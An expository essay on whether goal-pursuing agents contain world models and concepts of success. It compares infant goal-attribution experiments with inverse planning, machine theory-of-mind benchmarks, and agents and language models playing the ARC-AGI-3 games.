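Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, which they call having a world model. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

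Their theorem concerns goals made up of a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Let *n* be the maximum number of subgoals in a sequence. Let δ be the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent, so that with δ = 0.1 it succeeds at least 90% as often. Someone who can observe the agent's choices for different goals can then calculate an estimate *P̂* whose error is at most

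|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

If *P* is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and *n* is 51, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the true value. If *n* is 1,001 instead, the estimate is within about 0.024.

The proof has the agent choose between goals, as if placing a bet. Suppose a step on ice sometimes fails. The agent must attempt the step 100 times, and before starting it chooses between two goals, "succeed at most *k* times" and "succeed more than *k* times". A competent agent picks the likelier one. If it switches from the second goal to the first when *k* reaches about 80, we can infer from its choices that the step succeeds about 80% of the time. The agent needs something equivalent to this probability to choose well, even if it never states it.

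The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other
- the probabilities don't change over time
- the agent observes the whole state
- the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances

Sokoban breaks the first assumption because the player can't undo some pushes. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. He also shows that a smaller set of goals is enough.

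The bound is also uninformative when *n* is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about an agent that has learned only to reach single states, as in most of the experiments with relabelling. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that considers only the result of its next action can be optimal without revealing anything about these probabilities. To study agents between this kind and those the theorem covers, they trained one in a random world with 20 states. It failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but they could still recover an accurate model because it did well on average.

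Richens and colleagues say their proof shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. This claim is weaker than it may sound because, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, researchers apply the term "world model" to many different things, and even a policy can count as containing one. Such a model also need not contain any concepts, since it could list the result of every action in every state without grouping the states in which something is blocked or stacked.

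Richens and colleagues also argue that if researchers expect an agent to act sensibly after a change to its internal representation, they are already assuming that it has a causal model, so evidence from such interventions may be circular. This is a fair warning, but it applies less to the Sokoban experiment, because Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent would follow the altered plan, rather than assuming it would, and found that it usually did.

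### A concept of success

A person can recognise that a finished tower, a solved puzzle and a caught bus are all successes, although they look nothing alike.

Gopnik (1982), in *Words and plans*, argues that many of children's first words concern plans. "Gone" and "down" mark the kind of event an action should bring about, while "there" marks a plan's success and "oh dear" its failure. She links the concepts behind "gone" and "down" to solving problems by trial and error, and thinks they develop after 12 months. She links the more abstract concepts behind "there" and "oh dear" to a more insightful way of solving problems, after 18 months.

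Mandler thinks infants first understand trying at 8 to 10 months. Her account is compatible with Gopnik's if infants understand a failed reach before they see what it has in common with a fallen tower. Gopnik thinks children learn words like "there" because they are relevant to problems the children are already working on, which suggests that the concept helps them learn the word. But children who say "there" have heard adults say it in many different situations, so Gopnik's findings don't show that children would have connected those situations without language.

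In a goal-conditioned agent, the obvious counterpart to a goal concept is the test for whether the agent has reached its goal. This test returns 1 for every kind of success. When training uses relabelling, however, the test is part of the training program, and the policy network never has to represent its result.

The value function is a better candidate because the agent learns it. In the corridor example, a value near 0 means that the agent has reached the goal or is about to, whatever the goal is. But a very low value can mean either that the goal is impossible or that it is far away. An impossible goal has a value of −10, and one that is 50 steps away has a value of about −9.94. A low value therefore doesn't capture the meaning of "oh dear", which is that an attempt has gone wrong.

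A good test would keep the scene the same and change the goal. A red block on a green one is a success for an agent whose goal is red on top and a failure for one whose goal is green on top. The agent's representation of the outcome should differ between these cases, and in the successful case it should match the one the agent has when it reaches the right door in a maze. It should also affect what the agent does next. If a researcher sets it to "achieved" halfway through building a tower, the agent should stop building or start on another goal. If the researcher sets it to "failed", the agent should try another way.

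DECSTR has a component that partly behaves this way. Its program records successes and failures in the same form for all 35 goals, and changing that record would change which goals the agent practises. But the designers built the record, and it covers only the agent's own attempts. If DECSTR watched another robot arm drop a block while trying to build a tower, it would not record a failure.

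## Recognising a goal in another agent

Pursuing a goal and attributing one to another agent are different abilities, so DECSTR can build a tower but would not recognise another arm's failed attempt to build one. Similarly, a homing missile pursues an aircraft without representing that the pilot is trying to escape. To attribute a goal, an observer has to represent another agent's behaviour as tending towards some result and use this to predict what the agent will do when circumstances change.

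Psychologists have two main explanations of how infants come to recognise goals in other agents. On the action account, infants draw on their own experience. An infant who has wanted a rattle, reached for it and got it sees another person's reach in the same terms. On the efficiency account, infants assume that agents pursue their goals by the most efficient means available, so a detour round a table makes sense if the agent wants something on the other side. György Gergely and Gergely Csibra, who developed this view, call the assumption the teleological stance. Infants can apply it without having done anything similar themselves, as long as they can judge which routes are open and which are shorter.

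The two accounts lead to different predictions about how much infants understand before they can reach and how readily they see goals in things without arms.

### Reaches and detours

Most of the evidence comes from looking times, as in the starfish experiment. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* (2012) describes the method. Researchers show an infant the same event repeatedly, then one variation that fits what the infant should now expect and one that doesn't. If the infant looks longer at the variation that doesn't fit, this suggests that the infant expected the other one.

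Amanda Woodward (1998) showed infants of 6 and 9 months a hand reaching for and grasping one of two toys. She then swapped the toys' positions, and the hand reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the original place. Infants looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, although it followed the familiar path. They had apparently tracked which toy the hand was reaching for more than where it went. Infants did not show this pattern when a rod, rather than a hand, touched the toy.

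The result with the rod seems to favour the action account, since infants of this age have begun to use their hands. Six-month-olds who are good at reaching are also better at predicting where someone else's reach will end, which seems to support the same account. But this is only a correlation, and babies who are ahead in one respect may be ahead in others.

Gergely and colleagues (1995) showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle approached a large one by jumping over a barrier between them. The researchers then removed the barrier, and the small circle either made the same jump or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight path. A comparison group had first watched the same jump when the barrier was not in the way, and these infants did not look longer at the jump. This favours the efficiency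 account, because the infants' expectation depended on whether the barrier made the jump necessary, and the circles had no bodies like theirs.

The detour experiment alone doesn't quite establish that infants see a goal, because the leaf in Carey's argument against Mandler would also take a straighter course down the stream if somebody removed the rocks. But if somebody moved the grating, the leaf would not follow it to its new place. Woodward tested this kind of change.

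Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon (2005) applied Woodward's design to a self-propelled box. Five-month-old infants watched it move to a cone rather than a cylinder. After the objects changed places, the infants looked longer when the box went to the cylinder. Luo later reported a similar result at 3 months. A defender of the action account could say that infants learn what a goal is from their own reaching and then extend the idea to anything that moves by itself. This is plausible at 5 months but less plausible at 3 months, when infants have hardly begun to reach.

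Researchers have also disagreed about how much an infant must know about an agent's preferences to recognise its goal. In some experiments, infants stopped expecting an agent to pursue its earlier target once new objects appeared, which suggested they were waiting to learn which one it liked. But *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* (2012) reports that 9-month-olds did expect the agent to keep pursuing its target if it had previously reached it efficiently. Efficiency probably would not matter if infants had merely linked the agent with an object they had seen it touch.

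### Sticky mittens

The best test of the action account is to give infants experience of acting before they would normally have it. Amy Needham and colleagues did this with Velcro-covered mittens. Three-month-olds can swat at toys but can't grasp them, so the mittens make a toy stick to the hand that touches it.

Jessica Sommerville and colleagues (2005) gave 3-month-olds 200 seconds with sticky mittens, either before or after Woodward's test. Infants who had already worn the mittens looked longer when the hand reached for the new toy, but those who took the test first didn't. Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020) count six independent studies that found effects on how infants perceive other people's actions in *The sticky mittens paradigm*. In one of these studies, brain recordings showed that 4-month-olds who had trained with the mittens responded to a grasping hand much as 6-month-olds do.

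Taking part in an action therefore seems to help infants see its goal, as the action account predicts. A result from Amy Skerry, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke (2013) is harder for that account to explain. Their 3-month-olds used the mittens to pick up toys with nothing in the way, then watched a person reach over a barrier for an object. Once the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer when the person still made the high, curved reach than when the person reached directly. Infants whose mittens did not stick showed no difference. The trained infants had never had to reach around anything, so they could not have learned about efficient detours from their own reaching. Skerry and colleagues conclude that infants already expect efficiency, but need to know the goal before they can apply that expectation.

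Shari Liu and colleagues (2019) found the same expectation in untrained 3-month-olds. The infants showed it when the object visibly changed as the reaching hand touched it, but not when the change came after a short delay. When these experiments were pooled with Skerry's, the effect was larger in infants who had worn the mittens. Infants therefore seem able to learn what an action is for both by acting and by seeing a clear effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that infants could learn about efficiency by watching people in their first months, so a result at 3 months doesn't prove that the expectation is innate.

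In one sticky mittens study, infants failed the test when its toys differed from those they had trained with, so they seem to have learned a familiar game rather than a general concept. It is also unclear whether the mittens teach infants to reach. van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022), in *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, tested 96 Swedish 3-month-olds over two weeks and found no improvement in successful reaching. Klaus Libertus had run several of the earlier studies that did report an improvement. If the training helps infants understand reaches without helping them reach, motor skill can't explain the effect. The cause may be the experience of making something happen, or just a closer look at hands touching toys.

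### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that infants of 6 and 10 months also judge others by whether they help or hinder someone's goal. The infants watched a puppet try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down, and most infants later reached for the helper. Critics replied that infants just like whoever is there when the climber bounces happily at the top. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) compared the effects of the bouncing and the direction of the climber's gaze, and found that the gaze mattered, as expected if infants need to see where the climber is trying to go.

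Other researchers could not reproduce the basic preference for helpers. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone received detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper (*Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, 2020). The ManyBabies consortium then ran the hill experiment in 37 laboratories with 1,018 infants aged 5½ to 10½ months, of whom 567 met the criteria for the analysis. In the results, published by Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, about 49% chose the helper. In a version where the characters pushed an inanimate object, about 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

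This is strong evidence against a sizeable preference for helpers in the hill experiment at these ages, but much weaker evidence about whether infants recognise goals. To choose the helper, an infant has to recognise the climber's goal, see that one character brings the climber closer to it, like that character for doing so, and reach for that character. Failure at any of these steps would give the same result, whereas Woodward's and Gergely's experiments require only the first. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, say it is hard to tell whether the result reflects the phenomenon, the method or something else, such as the pandemic. The result does weaken the case that infants represent one agent's goal as being about another agent's goal, which is a large part of understanding help.

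Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) got a positive result with a different procedure. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, they showed 24 infants online videos in which one puppet dropped a ball, a second returned it, and a third ran off with it. When the helper and the thief appeared together, 22 infants looked longer at the helper, which received 61% of their looking time. In a second experiment with 48 infants, one of the characters departed from its usual behaviour one time in five, and the more helpful character's share fell to 54%, not reliably above chance. These infants were older than most of those in the large replication, the event was simpler, and they only had to look.

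The ManyBabies paper also warns that a longer look might express surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and this applies to every experiment described above. Woodward's and Gergely's designs partly guard against this problem, because the infants looked longer at the more familiar movement, and only when it clashed with a goal. This makes it more likely, but not certain, that the infants had recognised the goal.

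### Working backwards from actions to goals

Inverse planning turns the efficiency account into a calculation. The observer works out how an efficient agent would behave under each possible goal, then compares this with what the agent did. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum presented it in 2009 as a model of how adults read goals from movement. For a goal *g* and observed actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ in states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

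P(*g* | *a*₁ … *a*ₙ) ∝ P(*g*) × P(*a*₁ | *s*₁, *g*) × … × P(*a*ₙ | *s*ₙ, *g*)

where ∝ means "in proportion to" and P(*g*) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. Real agents make mistakes, so the model treats better actions as more probable without ruling out worse ones. One common rule is

P(*a* | *s*, *g*) ∝ exp(−β *d*)

Here *d* is the number of steps left after the action, and β sets how efficient the agent is. At β = 0 the agent moves at random.

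Suppose an agent on a grid wants either a ball three squares east or an apple three squares north, with equal probability at first. It can move in all four directions, but to simplify the arithmetic, assume that each of its first two steps is either north or east, and that β is 1. If it steps north, it is two steps from the apple and four from the ball. An agent that wants the apple would take that step with probability e⁻²/(e⁻² + e⁻⁴) = 0.88, and one that wants the ball would take it with probability 0.12. If a wall blocked the square immediately east of its starting position, the agent would have to step north first whichever object it wanted.

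| What the observer sees | Probability that it wants the ball |
|---|---|
| Open floor, one step north | 0.12 |
| Open floor, one step north and one east | 0.50 |
| Wall to the east, one step north | 0.50 |
| Wall to the east, one step north and one east | 0.88 |

If the agent takes these two steps on open floor, the observer remains undecided about its goal, but if there is a wall, the same steps are strong evidence that the goal is the ball. The infants Gergely tested were also sensitive to this difference.

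The method can also recognise a goal that the agent fails to achieve. If a robot arm drops a block while carrying it towards a half-built tower, its movements still fit the goal of building the tower. But someone has to supply the list of possible goals, a map of which objects obstruct others, and the rule for how agents act. These contain much of the knowledge that an infant would have to learn.

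### Two benchmarks from 2021

Two groups turned the infant experiments into tests for machines. AGENT, by Tianmin Shu and colleagues, consists of short three-dimensional animations on four themes: which object an agent prefers, whether it moves efficiently, whether its movements reveal a hidden obstacle, and how much effort it will make for a reward. The machine rates how surprising each ending is, and it passes if it rates the unexpected ending higher than the expected one.

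Shu and colleagues compared a neural network trained on examples with a Bayesian model that combined inverse planning and simulated physics. The Bayesian model came close to human judgements. The network did fairly well on the kinds of scene it had trained on and poorly on other kinds.

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, shows simple shapes moving around a grid seen from above. A machine first watches background episodes that each contain part of what it needs, and the tests then require it to combine them. In 2023, Gala Stojnić and colleagues published a comparison of neural networks with 11-month-old infants. The infants expected agents to go for objects rather than locations and to take efficient routes. The networks did not reproduce these expectations.

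Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had meanwhile solved most of the benchmark almost perfectly with a Bayesian model that estimates each agent's preferences and efficiency from a few episodes. Learned networks later narrowed the gap. IRENE, a network that Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues published in 2024, set new records on three of five tasks.

The early results show that a small network trained on a few thousand scenes doesn't learn on its own to assume that agents act efficiently. They don't show that networks can't learn to recognise goals. The Bayesian models didn't learn the assumption either, because their designers had built it in.

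### Reading goals from paths

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict where simulated pedestrians were going. The pedestrians had 24 possible destinations in six categories, such as getting food or attending class. Given some of a pedestrian's earlier journeys and the start of the current one, the network estimated what the pedestrian liked and which places the pedestrian believed were open, then used both estimates to predict the destination.

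The researchers compared it with an inverse planner that assumed pedestrians take near-shortest paths, as the simulated pedestrians did. The table gives the percentage of journeys for which each identified the right destination.

| Part of the path seen | Learned network | Inverse planner |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| 60% | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| 100% | 55.6% | 93.1% |

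Random guessing would succeed about 4% of the time, and relying on how often the pedestrian had visited each place would succeed 12.3% of the time. Halfway along the path, knowing someone's habits helps as much as knowing how people walk, and the network had learned the habits slightly better. The network still predicted the wrong destination in 44% of cases at the end of the path, when the pedestrian had already arrived. Doering and colleagues attribute this partly to the network averaging over all the steps, which dilutes the last one. They also found that it did just as well with pedestrians it had never seen, correctly predicting 56.9% of their destinations from the full path.

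They also tested whether the network's estimates of what the pedestrian liked affect its predictions. Halfway through a journey, they replaced these estimates with an equal liking for every place in another category. The probability that the network gave to that category rose by 34 percentage points on average. Some effect was likely by design, because the final prediction has to pass through these estimates, but the size and direction of the shift show that the network uses them sensibly.

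The network received no sentences, but its training data included each pedestrian's true preferences and beliefs, and the researchers chose the list of destinations in advance. It therefore meets the conditions on use and training but fails the one on design. It learned to apply categories it was given, which is a smaller achievement than learning that pedestrians have destinations at all.

Removing the estimate of beliefs changed the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, whereas removing the estimate of preferences lowered it a lot. In people, understanding beliefs seems to depend more on language than understanding goals does. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) found that deaf adults who grew up with an early form of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which had few signs for thinking and knowing, often failed tests of false belief and improved as they learned such signs. Studies of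 deaf children, however, find that they readily explain feelings by what people want.

Some recent systems rely heavily on language. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, used a language model to turn written rules and pictures into a formal description of a scene, and a separate program to do inverse planning on that description. In some tests, a player collects keys to reach a gem, and the same moves can imply different gems depending on whether a key opens doors of its own colour or of another. The combined system matched people's judgements better than language models that answered directly, including OpenAI's much larger o3. It also did better than a version in which the language model wrote the same description but then guessed the answer, so the planning step itself improved the match. But the system's knowledge of keys, doors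 and wanting came at least partly from text.

### From acting to reading others

These machines learned to recognise goals by watching other agents, or their designers gave them a theory of how agents act. None learned to do it by pursuing its own goals. The action account requires an agent that first learns to act and then applies what it has learned to another agent.

A goal-conditioned agent already has most of what it needs, because inverse planning multiplies exactly the kind of probabilities that its policy provides. If the agent can work out what another agent observes, it can put its own policy into the formula:

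P(*g* | *a*₁ … *a*ₙ) ∝ P(*g*) × π(*a*₁|*o*₁, *g*) × … × π(*a*ₙ|*o*ₙ, *g*)

In effect, the agent finds the goal under which it would have been most likely to do the same.

Roberta Raileanu and colleagues built agents of roughly this kind in 2018. Pairs of agents played small games in which the reward depended on both players' goals, and neither could see the other's goal. Each agent ran its own policy from the other player's position, searched for the goal that best explained the other's moves, and used that estimate to choose its own moves. The agents played better with the estimate than without it, both as partners and as opponents. So an agent can use what it has learned from acting to infer another agent's goal. However, the researchers programmed in the step that matters most to the action account. They had the agent treat the other player as the same kind of thing as itself by swapping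 the two players' places in the network's input.

An agent that uses its own policy to interpret others' behaviour is limited by what that policy has learned. If it has never learned to climb, it will assign low probability to a climbing agent's movements under every goal. Infants who see a goal in a sliding box don't have this limitation, and they may be using a more general estimate of which routes are short. An agent could get something similar from its value function, which estimates how close a state is to a goal and depends less on how a particular body moves. It would still have to learn values for states that its own body can't reach.

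An experiment modelled on the mittens would test whether acting helps an agent that has no such swap built in. One agent would learn to reach many goals in rooms without obstacles. A second would receive a recording of the first agent's observations but take no actions. Both would then train for the same short time on films of other agents. If the first learned to predict their goals faster, acting would have helped. The researcher could also add walls, as Skerry and colleagues did. An agent that expected others to go round a wall, and to stop making the detour once the wall was removed, would be using more than a memory of its own movements.

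## Finding a goal that nobody has stated

A player who starts an unfamiliar video game without instructions has to work out what counts as winning, usually before having won anything. Unlike an observer trying to tell where a pedestrian is going, the player has nobody to watch, but can press keys and see what changes.

Failure gives very little help with this. Suppose, as in relabelling, that a goal *g* is a test *f*ᵍ(*s*) that gives 1 for the screens that win and 0 for all others. If the player has passed through screens *s*₁ to *s*ₙ without winning, then

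P(*g* | no win so far) ∝ P(*g*) if *f*ᵍ is 0 for all *n* screens, and is 0 otherwise

Playing has ruled out the goals that the player already met, but it has not changed how likely the others are relative to one another. A person who sees a pattern in one corner and an unfinished copy of it elsewhere will probably try to finish the copy. That guess comes from P(*g*), the person's expectations about what goals are like. The rules of the game can also provide clues, since few designers include a paint bucket unless something needs painting. A player has to expect games to have a purpose to use such clues, and without any expectations can only search for the goal.

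### The ARC-AGI-3 games

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, presents 135 small games designed around this problem. The foundation published 25 of them and keeps the rest private so that nobody can train on them. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. The first level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

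In the game ls20, for example, the player moves around a map looking for a way to finish the level. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley describe its rules in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). An exit opens only when a certain symbol has the right shape, and the player changes the shape by visiting another object. The second level adds objects that replenish a limited supply of steps, the third makes the symbol's colour matter too, and by the eighth the player sees only part of the map.

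The designers use no letters, numbers, familiar pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They identify each game by a four-character code because a name might reveal the aim. But they assume that players have core knowledge of the kind Spelke attributes to infants. Players should expect objects to persist and collide, understand rotation and the difference between inside and outside, and know roughly how things fall and bounce. They should also recognise that some objects act with intent and pursue goals. The games therefore test whether players can use a concept of a goal that the designers assume they already have.

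The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, with ten people attempting each game, and kept only the games that at least two people completed. Its report that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game is solvable by some people, not that a typical person can solve them all.

An agent's score for a level depends on how many actions it takes:

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

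Here *a* is the agent's number of actions and *h* is the number a fairly good human player needed on a first attempt. If the human took 10 actions and the agent took 100, the agent scores (10/100)² = 1%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes fewer gets a small bonus. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 to 5, so an agent that matches the human on the first two levels and fails the rest scores (1 + 2)/15 = 20% for the game.

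Only actions in the game count, so an agent can reason for any length of time between moves. To save money, official runs stop an agent that has taken five times as many actions as a typical person. The agent in the example would have to stop after about 50 actions and score nothing for the level.

### Winning without looking for the goal

The foundation held a preview competition in the summer of 2025, with three public games and three private ones. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small image-processing network that learned during play to predict which actions would change the screen, and then favoured those actions. In vc33, where the player adjusts the volumes of objects until they reach given heights, it made nearly 350 clicks that had no effect before it learned which parts of the screen responded.

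The table shows four of the entries, with figures from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). The last column shows each agent's total actions divided by the number of levels it completed.

| Agent | Method | Levels completed | Score | Actions per completed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Network that predicts which actions change the screen | 18 | 12.58% | 14,200 |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of screens, plus a small learned value network | 13 | 6.71% | 8,400 |
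| Explore It Till You Solve It | Graph search without learning | 12 | 3.64% | 23,200 |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 8.04% | 2,400 |

StochasticGoose meets all three conditions for learning without language about as well as any agent could. Nobody instructed it in words, it learned from no text, and its designers did not sort the screen into kinds of object. But it explored without recognising a goal. It learned which actions change the screen, and an action that undoes progress changes the screen just as much as one that makes progress. If someone had secretly changed the winning condition, StochasticGoose would have played the same way until it happened to win.

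Blind Squirrel came slightly closer to representing a goal. Whenever it completed a level, it labelled the screens it had passed through with their distance from success and trained a network to rank actions accordingly. This gave it an estimate of progress, but only after it had first completed a level by search.

The graph-search agent, by Rudakov and colleagues, shows how far a program can get without learning anything general. It divides each screen into patches of a single colour and ranks them by how clickable they look. It records every screen it has reached and every action it has tried there. If the current screen has a promising untried action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it follows the shortest known route to a screen that has one.

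In runs of eight hours, it completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six games. Its official total of 12 covers only the private games, and a bug had sometimes trapped it in a loop. When Rudakov and colleagues limited it to 4,000 actions per game, it completed 10 levels in the private games. Random play completed 6, and Fluxonian, which used the language model GPT-4.1, completed 5 with about the same number of actions. So in 2025 a system using a language model could complete fewer levels than random play, although Fluxonian's higher score suggests that it was efficient on the levels it completed.

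A program with no concept of success can therefore reach many unstated goals if it can try enough actions. The method requires games where the same action always has the same result and the screen shows everything that matters. It fails when there are too many possible screens, as in the later levels of ls20.

ARC Prize acknowledged that random search could solve some preview games too easily, and made the full benchmark more resistant to it. Each new game had to pass an automated check in which a million random actions completed no level after the tutorial. The limit on actions is a bigger obstacle for an agent like StochasticGoose. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of vc33, so an official run would stop at around 250, before StochasticGoose had learned where to click. It could do better if it kept what it had learned on earlier levels, but it would still have to find each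 winning condition by luck.

### Language models catch up

The foundation's official leaderboard covers large models trained mostly on text, which receive each screen as data and reply with an action. Their scores rose very quickly in 2026:

| Date | Model | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
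| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |

The early failures were often failures to find the goal. The foundation examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as reported in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had found how to rotate a container by its fourth action and how to pour paint by its sixth. It never identified the goal, which was to use these actions to reproduce a picture shown in the corner. In another game, it found the right way to rotate and place pieces but aimed for the wrong arrangement and tracked a progress bar that did not exist.

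Expectations learned from text could also mislead a model. GPT-5.5 concluded that ls20 might be a version of Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. In terms of the formula, its P(*g*) strongly favored the goal of a different game.

Part of the later improvement came from better memory. The official harness, the software that passes screens to a model and stores its notes, discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that retained the reasoning and condensed long histories. With it, Sol completed all six levels of cd82, where no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Sol's overall score under these settings as 38.3%. That is nearly five times the official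 7.8%, but OpenAI claims only a tripling, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for both kinds of harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between actions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% with the second harness when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best score with the standard harness. It makes sense that memory matters this much, because a player has to remember what it has already tried in order to rule out goals.

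Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so search can't explain its results. It must have been good at guessing what wins an unfamiliar game, and it did this across games that look and work differently, which is good evidence of transfer. The later levels also require players to combine earlier discoveries. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the state of play. However, the scores don't show whether Astra represents its own goals and other agents' goals in the same way, or whether a representation of success inside the network guides its choices.

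### What separates the language models from the wordless agents

The scores are not evidence that language solved a problem that wordless learning could not, because the two kinds of agent played different games under different rules. The 2025 scores used the ratio of human to agent actions without squaring it, and the preview games were easier to search. For the same reasons, StochasticGoose's 12.58% and Opus 4.6's 0.50% are not evidence that the small network was better.

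The scoring rules changed after the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of 0.25% for Opus 4.6 in March, when the human standard was the second-best of ten players. The foundation's revised April paper uses a less demanding standard and reports 0.50% for the same model.

The language models also get some help in English from the official prompt, which begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model still has to find out which screens win, but the prompt indicates that some do, that the model should look for them, and that they are probably the sort of thing people put in games. StochasticGoose received no equivalent. More importantly, the models were trained on a vast amount of text, which no doubt includes many descriptions of games and how to win them. Astra therefore fails the condition on training, however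 well it performs without instructions.

Human players don't provide a language-free comparison either, since they can talk themselves through a game. Most have presumably played other games too. Participants in the foundation's tests also knew there was something to solve, because they were told they would earn $5 for each game they solved.

A fair comparison would give both kinds of agent the same games and the same number of actions. The public ARC-AGI-3 competition comes closer to this than the leaderboard does, because anyone can enter any kind of program. ARC Prize awarded its first milestone prizes for entries submitted by the end of June 2026, and all three winners used language models that anyone can download. Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won first place with a new entry called The Duck, in which a language model plays by writing and running short Python programs.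 The team reported that better base models improved its results and that tools it designed by hand made them worse. This suggests that a pretrained model helps with the later games, but the announcement doesn't give scores or compare The Duck with the old network.

The deadline for the second milestone was 30 September 2026. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* also offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent to score 100%. Entries must run without internet access, which excludes models like Astra that are available only through a company's servers.

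### People thinking aloud

A score doesn't show when a player worked out the goal. To find out, Liu, Warrier and colleagues had people talk while they played (*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, 2026). They analysed 144 completed playthroughs by 64 people across all 25 public games, and compared them with published records of language models. Most of the comparisons below use 119 successful runs by models in harnesses designed to help them remember, write out and test the rules.

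Sometimes a player guessed the goal straight away. In one game, a participant assumed that a green square at the end of a path was the goal and headed for it, and reaching it confirmed the guess. But this was unusual. Of the rules that people identified, they recognised only 4% before seeing them in action, compared with 7% to 11% for the models.

Liu and colleagues also counted the occasions on which a player did not yet know what a level's goal was:

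| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions when the goal was undetermined | 57 | 83 |
| Of these, occasions with at least one candidate goal | 36 (63%) | 79 (95%) |
| Information-seeking actions made without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Records that describe a rule only roughly | 50.0% | 14.3% |

The models nearly always put a possible goal into words, whereas people often tried things just to see what would happen. People also settled more often for a rough idea, such as that an enemy follows the player, without working out how far behind it stays. This fits the view that people can explore usefully, and represent rules well enough to act on them, before they have a precise description.

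But thinking aloud is a poor way to detect thoughts without words, because a participant may have a candidate goal in mind and not mention it. Asking people to talk continuously may also lead them to think more verbally than they otherwise would. The comparison is also limited because the study includes only successful games and GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, although the researchers' spot checks found few errors. Another 35.5% of the models' information-seeking actions combined several purposes, so these may include some exploration without a hypothesis.

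### Learning a game with and without advice

An experiment can come closer to isolating the effect of language by giving advice to only some players. Colas, Mills and colleagues did this in *Language and Experience* (2025) with ten simple video games in which coloured squares move around a grid. Of 120 participants, a third learned only by playing, a third also read advice from an earlier human player, and a third read advice from a computer model.

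Without advice, the median participant solved nine of the ten games within ten lives. Advice from another person reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25. It helped most when a game had hidden rules or many dangers, and least when success depended on quick reactions. About 64% of messages mentioned how to win, and messages that explained this in detail were especially helpful.

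Wrong advice could stop players from finding things out for themselves. In one game, a player who had read that harmless green blocks were dangerous avoided them for the first three rounds, while other players touched them about five times on average.

The researchers' computer model learns by comparing theories of the game. Each theory *T* is a small program that specifies what every colour does, what happens when two objects touch, and what wins or loses. Given experience *E* and advice *L*, the model estimates

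P(*T* | *E*, *L*) ∝ P(*E* | *T*) × P(*L* | *T*) × P(*T*)

P(*E* | *T*) measures how well the theory predicts what happened. P(*L* | *T*) is a language model's estimate of how likely someone who believed the theory would be to write that advice. P(*T*) is higher for theories with fewer rules. The model keeps 20 theories at a time and explores by causing events about which those theories make different predictions.

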